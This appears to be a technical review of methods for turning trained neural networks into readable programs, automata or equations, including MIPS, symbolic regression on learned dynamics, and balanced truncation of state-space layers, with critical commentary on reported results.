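The symbol ^ means exclusive or, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). It outputs 0 with carry 1, then 0 with carry 1, then 1 with carry 0. The output bits are 100 when read from the most significant bit, which is 4 in decimal. This is the ripple-carry method, the binary version of column addition.

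### Correct programs can be hard to read

Michaud and colleagues print all their successful programs in the appendix to the preprint, and some need further work. One network simulates a mass on a spring, with a force as input and the position as output. Its program starts with a = 64 and b = 57, then repeats

next_a = a + b − x − 57,  next_b = 121 − a,

and returns 64 − a, using the new value of a. The constants come from an arbitrary zero point and sign. Substituting p = 64 − a and q = b − 57 gives p' = p − q + x and q' = p, so the program computes

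y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t).

This is exactly the rule that generated the training data. The program for the logical AND of two input bits is worse because it uses two state variables and a six-clause formula, although the task requires no memory. Such a program may reflect how the network works, but it explains the task poorly.

### Which tasks failed

MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy, the criterion for solving a task, on 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already removed tasks their networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures occurred after training. Success depended heavily on the kind of formula required.

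| Formula needed | Solved | Example solved | Examples failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17 of 18 | Sum of the last seven numbers | Motion in a magnetic field |
| Boolean | 10 of 15 | Binary addition | Parity of the last four bits |
| Found by integer search | 5 of 27 | Addition modulo 3 | Addition modulo 4 to 8, addition in bases 3 to 7 |
| Not expected to work | 0 of 2 | None | Palindromes, image dithering |

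Michaud and colleagues give two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states are close to a lattice but too irregular, so MIPS labels a few of them with the wrong integer and no short formula fits the table. This happened with |current| − |previous|, a formula simple enough for the search to find easily. In other cases, the network uses a continuous variable, so there is no finite table to find. MIPS failed for this reason on the tasks that involve finding the most frequent integer.

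The method's own limits probably explain some failures more simply. The parity of the last four bits requires 16 states, which can be labelled in about 21 trillion ways, too many to try. The parity of the last three bits requires eight states, which can be labelled in only 40,320 ways, and MIPS solved it. In base-3 addition, the output digit is (b + c + d) mod 3, which takes seven symbols in the search's notation, one over the limit. Formula length doesn't explain the failure on addition modulo 4, because its formula is no longer than the one for modulo 3. The networks for modulo 4 to 8 used between 2 and 67 hidden variables, compared with one for modulo 3, so the difficulty probably arose when MIPS tried to find integers in the hidden states.

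The comparison with a language model is now mainly of historical interest. In January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The conditions were also very different. GPT-4 Turbo was given a short example and three attempts, while each MIPS network trained on tens of millions of generated sequences.

### Scattered hidden states

The lattice test is sensitive to small irregularities. Suppose the four states above are recorded as 1.7, 3.23, 6.18 and 7.7. The first two gaps are now 1.53 and 2.95 instead of 1.5 and 3. The usual procedure for finding a common divisor keeps taking remainders until one is zero, and for these gaps it returns 0.01. Any numbers with two decimals fit a grid that fine, so the fit is not evidence that the states form a lattice.

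MIPS therefore stops when the remainder falls below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, the steps are 2.95 − 1.53 = 1.42 and 1.53 − 1.42 = 0.11, so the estimated spacing is 1.42. The true spacing is 1.5, and the errors of 0.05 and 0.03 in the two starting values have added up to 0.08. States near the origin still get the right integers, but a state nine steps away lies at 13.5, and 13.5/1.42 rounds to 10. A nearly perfect lattice can therefore produce a table with a few wrong entries. To reduce these errors, MIPS tries many tolerances on small regions of the data and keeps the lattice that describes the states most briefly, counting both the size of the integers and the remaining errors.

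MIPS then accepts the lattice if its reconstruction error is below a cutoff. The error is 0 for a perfect lattice and 1 if there is no structure, and any cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 gave the same results. If the states are scattered throughout the space, they fail this test, and MIPS has no table from which to write a program.

### Why exact recovery is possible

The training data contain no errors, so a single wrong answer rules out a program. With noisy data, an analyst has to decide how many mismatches to accept. Discrete states also allow rounding to remove small errors completely, whereas an equation with continuous variables keeps a coefficient of 0.998 that should be 1. Finally, the table is finite, so a program can be checked against all 16 of the adder's transitions and its starting state. If it matches them, it matches the table on inputs of any length.

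The network may still deviate from the table on long inputs. In a hypothetical parity network with the rule h' = |x − 1.001h|, a state of 1 should stay at 1 while the input is 0. After ten zeros it has grown to 1.010, which still rounds to 1, but after 406 zeros it has passed 1.5 and rounds to 2. The benchmark's sequences have only 10 or 20 items, too few to reveal this drift. Ruling it out requires showing that the update rule maps a small neighbourhood of each state into the neighbourhood of the correct next state.

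Michaud and colleagues also proved the adder program correct with Dafny, a language for verified programs, after translating and annotating it by hand. The printed proof covers pairs of ten-bit inputs, and there are only about a million of these, so a computer could also have tested them all. The proof shows that the program adds correctly, but not that it matches the network's behavior.

### Finite automata

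Researchers were extracting finite automata from recurrent networks long before MIPS. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the clustering of hidden states to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992. It also cites a 1996 proof by Casey that any network that robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its hidden states to correspond to that automaton. The paper's method keeps the most common transition from each cluster for each input symbol, and splits clusters to resolve conflicts. Such a method can handle scattered hidden states, but its automaton may not match the network at every step.

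Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), instead build an automaton from the network's outputs on chosen strings. They then search for a string on which the two differ and use it to correct the automaton. Failing to find such a string does not prove that none exists. Most of these methods assume a small set of input symbols, but *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) allows very large or infinite alphabets. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022) designs the network for extraction from the start.

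Discrete states can also emerge without any special design. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) followed a 100-unit network as it learned running parity. They trained it on all sequences of up to ten bits and treated two sequences as the same state if they led to the same hidden vector. The automaton extracted this way first grew into a tree with a separate branch for every sequence, which amounts to memorising the examples. The states then merged until the automaton was finite, and the network suddenly became accurate at every length. In their tests, such networks remained accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 bits. The final automaton had many redundant states, but a standard algorithm reduced it to the two that parity requires.

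Merging required enough training data and small initial weights. Otherwise the networks still fitted the training set but performed at chance on 100-bit sequences, so there was no general algorithm to extract.

Van Rossem and Saxe say the learned automaton is guaranteed to be correct if the training data include all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states the task needs, but this condition is too weak. To guarantee that two automata with m and n states are equivalent, they must agree on all sequences of up to m + n − 2 symbols. For parity, training on sequences of up to ten bits therefore guarantees correctness only if the learned automaton has at most ten states. Van Rossem and Saxe did show directly that their automaton was correct, by reducing it to the correct two-state automaton.

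### Weighted automata and approximation guarantees

A weighted automaton assigns each string a number, such as its probability. It multiplies a starting vector by one matrix for each symbol and then by a final vector, so each symbol changes the state linearly. Its Hankel matrix has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix, and each entry is the number assigned to the combined string. The rank of this matrix is the minimum number of states a weighted automaton needs to reproduce every entry.

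According to *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (2023), recurrent networks correspond to Hankel matrices of infinite rank, so a finite weighted automaton can only approximate them. For a one-letter alphabet, a theorem by Adamyan, Arov and Krein shows that the smallest possible spectral-norm error with k states equals the (k + 1)th singular value of the Hankel matrix. The 2023 paper shows how to construct the best approximation of a given automaton. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021) applies the same theory to networks trained on sequential data. The guarantee is much stronger than a good test score, but strings over one letter differ only in length, which leaves out most of what makes language difficult.

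### Successors and harder cases

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi et al., 2026) extends program extraction to transformers, which access earlier inputs directly instead of carrying a hidden state. In its Discrete Transformer, attention only copies values from one position to another, and small networks, usually with two inputs, do the arithmetic. Training gradually makes each choice of input all-or-nothing, and PySR then finds a formula for each small network. The variables can be real numbers, so the method needs no lattice and also works on tasks such as moving averages, which MIPS cannot handle.

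On the spring task, the Discrete Transformer usually learned the same recurrence as the MIPS program. When Zhang and colleagues hid the two previous outputs, it found an equivalent rule, y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1). They report that it solved 20 of 24 discrete tasks and MIPS solved 21. Its program for binary addition was 99% accurate, while the MIPS program is exact. The comparison includes only three of the 30 tasks that MIPS had failed, and the Discrete Transformer failed those too. The Discrete Transformer handles a wider range of variables than MIPS, but there is little evidence that it can solve MIPS's harder discrete tasks. It also requires a special architecture, so it cannot extract programs from an existing transformer.

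Language models can now write the programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), a model writes Python code that imitates attention patterns, and the code can replace some of a transformer's components without changing its behaviour much. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol translated a network that plays the game Breakout into code that matched it in every game state. However, another language model had written that network's weights directly, setting only a few per cent of them, often to large values. A comparable trained network used nearly all its weights, with a median size of 0.08, so the Breakout result is weak evidence that the approach would work on trained networks.

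Small trained networks can still be difficult to explain. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases for full interpretation. One of the recurrent networks has ten parameters and has to identify the second largest of two real numbers, which is the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 cases. Because the inputs are continuous, there is no finite table of transitions to check. A program that always picks the smaller number would be more accurate than the network but not perfectly faithful to it.

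## Lorenz, neural populations and the atmosphere: putting equations in place of a trained network

A program that MIPS extracts can run in place of the network it came from. Equations can do the same for networks with continuous hidden states, but they match the network only approximately. The analyst fits a formula to the inputs and outputs of one part of the network after training, rather than during it, and then replaces that part with the formula.

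The part to replace is usually a small feedforward network f, which takes the present state and returns its rate of change. It has no memory of its own, but it is recurrent in use, because a numerical solver adds its output to the state and feeds the result back in:

h(t + Δt) = h(t) + Δt · f(h(t)).

Replacing f therefore replaces the update rule of a recurrent system, and any error in the formula re-enters the system at every step.

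### SymTorch on the Lorenz system

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a software package for replacing parts of a neural network with formulas. The package runs PySR separately on each output of the chosen part, then swaps in the selected formulas. Gradients can pass through the formulas, so the rest of the network can continue training.

The test used a simulated Lorenz trajectory of 160,000 steps, half for training and half for testing. A fixed random matrix mixed the three Lorenz variables into ten observed ones, and the model has to predict the rates of change of all ten. A linear encoder compresses the observations to three latent variables, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units computes their rates of change, and a linear decoder converts these to rates of change for the ten observed variables. Only the middle network is nonlinear, so it has to learn the dynamics.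 It is also the part that becomes recurrent in use, while the encoder and decoder only change coordinates.

PySR could use addition, subtraction and multiplication, with at most 35 nodes per formula. It returned

ḣ₀ = (11.59 − 0.14h₂)(h₂ − h₀) + (0.82h₁ + 4.16)(0.61h₀ + h₁ + 0.50h₂ + 7.09) − 34.48
ḣ₁ = −h₀(0.34h₁ + 4.46) − (h₁ + 0.53)(0.01h₂² − 16.31) + 8.72h₂
ḣ₂ = (h₀ − h₂ + 48.96 + 0.04h₁(h₁ + h₂))(18.03 − 0.18h₀) − (11.46 − 0.86h₂)h₁ − 884.58.

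These look nothing like the Lorenz equations. The arbitrary latent coordinates explain only some of the difference. The Lorenz equations contain no terms above second degree, and an affine change of coordinates can't create any, yet the printed equations contain cubic terms such as −0.01h₁h₂². The Lorenz system also shrinks volumes at the same rate everywhere (13.7 per time unit with these parameters), and an affine change preserves that rate. In the printed equations, the rate is about 10.8 at the origin and falls by about 2.1 for every unit increase in h₁. One likely reason is that the Lorenz attractor is almost a surface, so data from it give little information about how the time derivatives change away from that surface. Quite different formulas can therefore fit equally well.

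Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder and decoder while keeping the equations fixed. The table gives the errors in the predicted rates of change on the test half of the trajectory.

| Middle part of the model | Mean squared error | Typical error, relative to the spread of the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.18 | 3.1% |
| Equations | 15.65 | 4.3% |
| Equations after fine-tuning | 12.66 | 3.8% |

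The equations nearly doubled the squared error, and fine-tuning removed about 40% of the increase. But when the models ran forward on their own predictions over 200 new trajectories with random starting points, both versions with equations had much lower errors than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted its single training trajectory.

The new test uses unfamiliar starting points as well as longer forecasts, so either could explain the difference in results. The network remained the most accurate model on the training trajectory, so the unfamiliar states probably matter more than forecast length. Random starting points can lie far from the attractor, where a ReLU network extrapolates linearly but the true rates are quadratic. Measuring the error in the rates along the 200 new trajectories would distinguish between the two explanations.

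The experiment shows that the replacement works, but not that the network was needed. The ten observed variables are exact mixtures of three, so principal component analysis would find suitable coordinates without training. In those coordinates, a library of the ten polynomial terms up to second degree contains every term in the exact equations.

### One-step error and rollout error

One-step error measures how accurate a model's predictions are when each starts from a true state. Rollout error measures how accurate they are when the model continues from its own earlier predictions. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

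Suppose the true rule is h(t+1) = 0.999h(t) and the fitted rule is h(t+1) = 1.001h(t). The one-step error is only 0.2% of the state, but after 1,000 steps from h = 1, the true state is 0.37 and the model's is 2.72. The state decays if the coefficient is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, and the average one-step error does not measure this difference. In a chaotic system, even a correct rule amplifies earlier errors. The model may also drift to states that the training data did not cover, where its one-step errors are larger.

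Contracting systems tolerate errors much better. If a state keeps 94% of its value at each step, a constant error of ε per step adds up to at most ε/(1 − 0.94), or about 17ε, so a fairly inaccurate equation may be good enough for a long rollout.

Rollout error can also mislead. In a chaotic system, the mean squared error of a perfect model with a slightly wrong starting state eventually approaches twice the variance of the data. A model that always predicts the average has an error equal to the variance, so over a long rollout it has a lower error than the perfect model. A study should therefore report the one-step error on new states and the rollout error over a stated horizon. For chaotic systems, it should also compare long-run behaviour, for instance by the state-space distance.

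### A learned memory for an atmospheric model

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells about 100 km wide, which is too coarse to represent storms and other convection directly. Instead, they estimate the effect of these unresolved processes on each cell with a formula or network called a parameterisation. Most parameterisations use only the cell's present state, although convection also depends on what earlier storms left behind, such as moist patches and pools of cold air. *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation* (Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned memory to the parameterisation.

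An encoder compresses a window of past measurements into a few memory variables z. A prediction network then estimates the unresolved effect from z and the present state x. A decoder reconstructs the past measurements from z, which Schönfeld and colleagues found important for keeping the memory predictable. The encoder is not recurrent, since it reads the whole window afresh at every step. They want to replace it with

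dz/dt = f(z, x),

so that a climate model would only have to carry z forward instead of storing the history.

Such a rule may not exist. If the encoder compresses two different histories to the same z, the next value of z can differ between them, and the memory then appears to change at random. Symbolic regression is slow and very sensitive to this scatter, so Schönfeld and colleagues first train a flexible network to predict the rate of change of z from z and x. If this network fails, a short formula will almost certainly fail too. They use the network's score to choose the number of memory variables and the strength of regularisation. They also track the worst-predicted variable, because the equations are coupled and errors in one variable can spread to the others.

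A short formula may not exist even when the score is good, and a poor score may only mean that training went badly. Schönfeld and colleagues cite the universal approximation theorem to support the test, but the theorem guarantees only that a large enough network can represent the rule, not that training will find it.

Choosing a function library was also hard, because training creates the memory variables and no physical theory predicts their equations. The group tried polynomials up to fourth degree, which already gives 330 terms for six memory variables and one input. As an alternative, they used QLattice, a symbolic regression tool that builds formulas from basic operations. A brief trial of PySR gave worse results.

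Their simpler test used Lorenz-96, a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables, each coupled to 32 fast ones. The parameterisation has to represent the combined effect of the fast variables. The flexible network explained 93.5% of the variance in the memory's rates of change, and a linear equation explained 86%. They kept the linear equation and retrained the prediction network on the memory it produced. In a simulation of 50,000 time units, this model's distribution of the slow variables had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 from the true distribution, compared with 0.007 for the encoder and about 0.2 for models without memory.

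Rainfall was harder to model. The data came from a 30-day global simulation with a resolution of 2.5 km, averaged to 80 km. The flexible network reached an R² of 0.82 for the rates of change, compared with 0.65 for QLattice's nonlinear equation and 0.50 for a linear equation. The group then trained each equation's constants together with the prediction network, over progressively longer rollouts. After this training, the linear equation gave better results than the nonlinear one.

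A linear equation can work here partly because its components decay, with half-lives from about 50 minutes to 2.8 hours. Even the slowest keeps only about 94% of its value after each 15-minute step, so errors can't build up indefinitely. But the nonlinear equation didn't drift either, so stability does not explain why it did worse. Schönfeld and colleagues say that the linear equation could adapt more flexibly during rollout training.

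On four days of unseen data, the R² for rainfall was 0.52 without memory, 0.67 with the encoder and 0.62 with the linear equation. The linear equation kept two-thirds of the encoder's gain. Over tropical land, rainfall in the reference simulation peaks at about 18:30. The models with memory reproduced this closely, while the model without memory placed the peak at noon. Over tropical oceans, memory brought no clear benefit, and the models that used it had a larger constant bias.

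After rollout training, the equation's constants serve to predict rainfall rather than to imitate the encoder, so the final equation may be accurate without being faithful to the encoder. The equation also has the same form as a linear state-space layer, so one could train it directly. Schönfeld and colleagues propose a related approach for future work. Without a comparison to a directly trained equation, it is unclear how much the encoder contributed.

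The rainfall test was also easier than real use, because the memory received recorded atmospheric conditions at every step and the predicted rain never affected the later weather. The Lorenz-96 experiment was the only one in which predictions affected later states.

### Neural populations and partly known equations

Sometimes most of the equations are known and a network only has to learn the missing part. Chesebro, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations*, train such models on chaotic data. Fitting long rollouts directly failed, and the model usually settled on the average of the time series. They therefore add a feedback term during training that pulls the simulated state towards the data:

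dx/dt = known(x) + network(x) + K(data − x).

This feedback is gentler than the teacher forcing described earlier, which overwrites the state. When all variables are observed, small errors that would normally grow at rate λ grow at rate λ − K. For the Rössler system, λ is about 0.1 and Chesebro and colleagues used K = 0.25, so errors shrink at a rate of about 0.15 in the directions the feedback controls.

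Too much feedback hides a model's errors by keeping even a poor model close to the data. A constant error δ in the learned rate of change displaces the state by roughly δ/(K − λ), which is 6.7δ for K = 0.25 but only 0.1δ for K = 10. With clean data, the feedback is zero for a correct model, so that model still has the lowest possible loss.

After training, sparse regression approximates the network's part with equations built from a few library terms. It fits them to the network's output at the sampled states and discards the remainder. Chesebro and colleagues call this a "sparsifying projection" and don't claim that it makes the network itself interpretable. They test whether the discarded remainder mattered by running the equations forward with the feedback reduced or removed.

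In the Rössler test, two of the three equations were supplied and the network had to learn the third, dy/dt = x + 0.2y. The regression returned 1.01x + 0.17y, which has the right terms but a second coefficient that is 15% too low. Further tuning brought both coefficients to their true values to three decimal places.

The main application starts from simulations of 1,000 spiking neurons. An existing model describes their average activity with four variables, but it assumes that every neuron connects to every other, whereas in the cortex only 1–5% of possible connections exist. The network learned corrections for the firing rate r and the mean voltage v. Sparse regression reduced these to nine terms. The correction to the firing-rate equation, for instance, is

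φ₁s + φ₂rs + φ₃vs + c₁,

where s is the average synaptic activity and the other symbols are fitted constants.

Chesebro and colleagues say that the symbolic correction generalises across connection probabilities, but the printed equations were fitted at 50% connectivity and need retuning at other levels. The reported extrapolation from training at 30–90% connectivity down to 5% used the trained network rather than the equations. This application also doesn't test the method on chaos, because the chosen parameters produce stable oscillations.

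The learned model predicts that sparser populations are less synchronised and oscillate faster. Three sets of recordings from rats and humans show the predicted order of synchrony. However, the recordings differ in species, brain region and task, and nobody measured the connectivity directly. Chesebro and colleagues therefore treat the agreement as an indirect consistency check.

### Whether going through a network helps

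An analyst could fit equations directly to the raw data, but the usual argument for training a network first is that it smooths the data. If readings come every 0.01 hours and each has an independent error of 0.01, the difference between neighbouring readings gives a rate of change with a typical error of 1.4 per hour. A trained network provides smooth rates at as many points as the analyst wants.

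Chesebro and colleagues' test on a chaotic electrical circuit seems to support this argument. They simulated three variables and added noise five times as large as the signal to one of them, x. Direct sparse regression did not find the x² term in the unknown equation at any of the five sparsity settings. Regression on the trained model's output found the correct terms, but not the correct coefficients. However, the trained model also had the other two equations. One of them, dz/dt = y − x − 0.5z, can be rearranged to give x from y and z, which had little noise. The direct regression did not use these known equations, so they may explain much of the trained model's advantage.

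In *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026) compared the two routes on a simulated model of bacteria adapting to new nutrients. They ran PySR on the simulation data and on the output of a neural differential equation, a network trained to give the state's rate of change. The table shows how many of the model's three equations PySR recovered.

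| Data given to PySR | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Output of the trained network | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The network helped with noisy data but did harm with clean data. The equation it lost was

dψ/dt = 2.079 − 3.78φ − λ − λψ,

where λ is the growth rate. The last term averages only 0.045, and PySR missed it on the output of both networks. After training on noisy data, the result was 2.006 − 3.67φ − λ, in which the other constants partly compensate for the missing term. The smoothing that removes noise can therefore also remove a small but real effect. Direct regression on the noisy data did worse on this equation, returning only 1.410 − λ.

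Under noise, the two routes differ by one equation, and they used different data. Ioannou and colleagues trained the network on sparse samples from 12 nutrient changes, while the direct regression used one densely sampled change. They also gave PySR the growth rate λ as an input. Without it, PySR recovered only one equation even from clean simulation data, because λ contains a fraction that is almost constant over the recorded range.

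A larger comparison comes from astronomy, although it involves no rollouts of the extracted equation. In *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability*, Alford, Gu and colleagues (2026) predict how long a three-planet system will last before two planets come too close. They trained a network on more than 100,000 simulations and used PySR to turn its predictor into equations. They also ran two versions of PySR directly on the simulation data, and the table shows the better one. The error is in powers of ten of the instability time, and accuracy is the share of systems correctly classified by whether they last at least a billion orbits.

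| Test systems | Error, through network | Error, direct | Accuracy, through network | Accuracy, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near orbital resonances | 1.34 | 1.22 | 81% | 78% |
| Random | 1.42 | 1.34 | 72% | 62% |
| Regular grid | 1.52 | 1.57 | 60% | 80% |

Alford and colleagues say that both direct versions perform worse than their method, but these figures are mixed. They also report that the equations obtained through the network extrapolated better to five-planet systems. The network may have helped by filling in missing data. The simulations stopped after a billion orbits, so they recorded no instability time for the more stable systems, but the network estimates times of up to a trillion orbits, and PySR could fit those estimates.

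## State-space layers and linear models of hidden states

A state-space layer with fixed coefficients needs no search for equations, because it is already a set of linear ones:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t),  y(t) = C h(t) + D u(t),

where D carries the input straight to the output. Size is what makes a trained layer hard to read. The layers discussed below start with 128 to 384 state variables each, and the aim is to replace each one with a smaller linear system that turns the same inputs into nearly the same outputs.

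### Balanced truncation

An analyst cannot simply delete the state variables with the smallest weights. A variable may respond weakly to inputs but affect the output strongly, and a change of coordinates can make any single weight large or small. Balanced truncation, a method from control theory, measures both effects over all time steps:

P = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + A² BBᵀ (Aᵀ)² + …
Q = CᵀC + Aᵀ CᵀC A + (Aᵀ)² CᵀC A² + …

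P is large in the directions of the state that inputs drive strongly, and Q is large in those that strongly affect later outputs. Both sums are finite if the layer is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of A has size below 1. The square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ are the Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which stay the same under any linear change of coordinates. One such change turns both P and Q into the diagonal matrix of these values. Each new variable combines the old ones and has its own σ, and the analyst keeps the r variables with the largest σ and deletes the rest.

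The reduced layer is also stable, and its error has a known limit. As Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, the worst-case error is at most twice the sum of the discarded values:

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ) ‖u‖,

where ŷ is the reduced layer's output and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all time steps.

Suppose an analyst deletes a single mode with a recurrence factor of 0.1 and an input-output gain of 0.01. Its Hankel singular value is 0.01/(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.0101, so the bound is twice that, 0.0202. The worst input is a constant one, which gives an error of 0.01/(1 − 0.1), or 0.0111, so the bound is almost twice the true error. Adding 0.00101 to D reduces the worst-case error to 0.0101, which equals the singular value and is the lowest error any model without a state can achieve.

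A mode with the same gain but a recurrence factor of 0.99 has a singular value of about 0.50, and deleting it can cause an error of 1. Removing a slowly decaying mode can therefore cause a large error even when its weights are small.

The method is most useful when several variables carry overlapping information. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of two memories that fade by factors of 0.9 and 0.8, each receiving the input with weight 1. Separately, the memories would have singular values of 5.26 and 2.78, so neither looks negligible, but the combined layer has singular values of 7.80 and 0.24, and one variable is nearly enough. Balanced truncation reduces the layer to a single memory with a factor of 0.866 and a gain of 1.94. For a constant input of 1, the original output settles at 15 and the reduced one at 14.56, while deleting the faster-fading memory would give 10. A variant called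 singular perturbation keeps the steady-state value of 15 exactly, which is why *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models* (2024) considers it alongside truncation.

The number of states is an imperfect measure of how simple a layer is, because some layers are easy to describe but cannot be approximated well with fewer states. For example, a layer that delays its input by 100 steps needs 100 state variables, all with a singular value of 1. Any linear system with fewer states has a worst-case error of at least 1, which is no better than always outputting zero.

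### Reducing trained layers

*Laughing Hyena Distillery* (2023) tried balanced truncation on layers of trained language models with 125 to 155 million parameters, and some of the reductions showed signs of numerical instability. *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers* (2024) applied the same method to S4 layers and used the result as the starting point for further training.

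Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, explain that retraining was necessary because the Hankel singular values of layers trained the usual way fall slowly, so a much smaller linear system cannot match the layer. They therefore add the sum of these values to the training loss, which encourages the network to learn layers that truncation can shrink. To reduce the computation this requires, they build A from two-by-two blocks that rotate and shrink the state, so the time needed to compute P and Q grows with the square of the number of states instead of the cube.

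The table shows test accuracy in per cent after truncation, without retraining. Guessing would score about 10% on the two image-recognition tasks and 50% on the others. In the Pathfinder tasks, the network classifies images by whether a path connects two points.

| Task | States per layer | No penalty, 60% removed | No penalty, 80% removed | Penalty, 60% removed | Penalty, 80% removed | Penalty, 90% removed |
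|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale photographs | 384 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 51.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 128 | 91.3 | 11.1 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 87.0 |
| Film reviews | 192 | 71.5 | 51.3 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Pathfinder | 256 | 60.2 | 50.4 | 65.9 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| Pathfinder, large images | 256 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 87.7 | 54.0 | 52.0 |

Schwerdtner and colleagues conclude that their models can shrink by up to 90% with acceptable accuracy. That holds for the film-review model, but the photograph model loses 30 points of accuracy when the reduction goes from 80% to 90%, and both Pathfinder models are close to guessing at 80%. The penalty barely changed the singular values of the smaller Pathfinder model, which is consistent with its poor accuracy.

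A smaller state also doesn't make these layers readable. At 80%, the photograph model has about 77 states per layer, and after a further change of coordinates, 77 eigenvalues describe how they fade and oscillate. But each layer still has 512 inputs and 512 outputs after truncation, so B and C contain about 79,000 numbers.

Chahine and colleagues remove states during training instead. Their method, CompreSSM, pauses training a few times early on, computes the Hankel singular values of each layer, and keeps the fewest states whose values add up to a chosen share of the total. This is safe only if states that look unimportant early stay unimportant. A theorem by Weyl limits how far the values can move in one training step, but their order can still change. In practice the order stayed fairly stable. When the group deleted random states or the most important ones instead, the networks never recovered.

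The next table gives the smallest models they report for each task, with accuracies averaged over the best three of five runs. The ListOps task is to compute the result of nested operations on lists, and the AAN task is to decide whether two papers are related.

| Task | Full states | Full accuracy | Final states | Accuracy after reduction | Accuracy when trained at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
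| Photographs | 384 | 86.5 | 57 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 97.3 | 13 | 95.9 | 92.6 |
| ListOps | 256 | 49.7 | 82 | 51.8 | 46.3 |
| AAN | 256 | 87.3 | 84 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Film reviews | 192 | 84.7 | 95 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| Pathfinder | 256 | 98.3 | 35 | 96.6 | 97.3 |

Training a large network and then reducing it clearly helped on photographs and digits. The ListOps gain is less certain, because reduced models with 110 to 214 states scored only 47.1 to 49.2. On the last three tasks, a small network trained from the start did at least as well as a reduced one. On Pathfinder, 35 states are enough for 96.6%, so the failure in the earlier table comes from those particular networks, not the task.

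The two groups also disagree about the penalty. In Chahine and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the penalty slowed training about 16-fold and lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 95.9% before any truncation. Schwerdtner and colleagues' penalised networks kept 98.9% accuracy after losing 80% of their states. Differences in layer design and implementation may explain the disagreement.

### Where the guarantee ends

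The error bound covers one linear layer that receives the same input before and after truncation. A trained network has nonlinear functions between its layers, and truncating one layer slightly changes the input to each later layer. If the first of six layers has an error of 0.01 and each of the other five can triple it, the bound on the final error is 0.01 × 3⁵, or 2.43, which is probably useless. The actual error may be far smaller, but finding out requires testing the whole network. This is why both groups report accuracy as well as singular values.

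The guarantee fails within a single Mamba layer because the layer's coefficients depend on the current input, so there is no fixed A whose powers the analyst could add up. The input sets a step size Δ, and a state variable with decay rate a keeps a fraction exp(−aΔ) of its value. With a = 1, the variable keeps 99% of its value after a token with Δ = 0.01 but less than 1% after a token with Δ = 5.

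Chahine and colleagues consider three ways to handle this. Computing P and Q separately for every possible input is impractical. A single pair that works for all inputs takes a lot of computation to find and may not exist. Averaging the matrices over inputs and reducing the average system takes less computation, but they warn that the average system may not be stable.

The average can also misrepresent the layer's memory. Suppose half of all tokens have Δ = 0.01 and half have Δ = 5. The average decay factor is about 0.5, so the average system loses 99.9% of its state in ten steps. The real layer keeps 90% of its state through ten tokens with Δ = 0.01, then loses nearly all of it at the first token with Δ = 5. Averaging also obscures the effect of rare inputs. If only one token in 10,000 writes to a certain state variable, that variable looks almost unused, even if the network depends on it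 whenever the token appears.

Work on the newer Mamba-2 estimates the two matrices from recorded runs instead. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) states that no truncation guarantee holds for such layers and tests the reduced network end to end. *GHOST* (2026) likewise ranks state channels by how strongly data drive them and how much they affect the output. Both methods measure which states mattered for the sampled text, so other kinds of text could need different states.

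Mamba-2 also makes the choice of hidden coordinates more arbitrary. Each of its heads (parallel units within a layer) multiplies its whole state by one number, a(t), at each step. Every direction in the state therefore fades at the same rate, whereas in an S4 layer the eigenvalues of A distinguish directions that fade at different rates. As a result, any invertible change of coordinates leaves a Mamba-2 head's recurrence in the same form. This makes compression simpler, but the recurrence can't be used to choose one set of variables over another.

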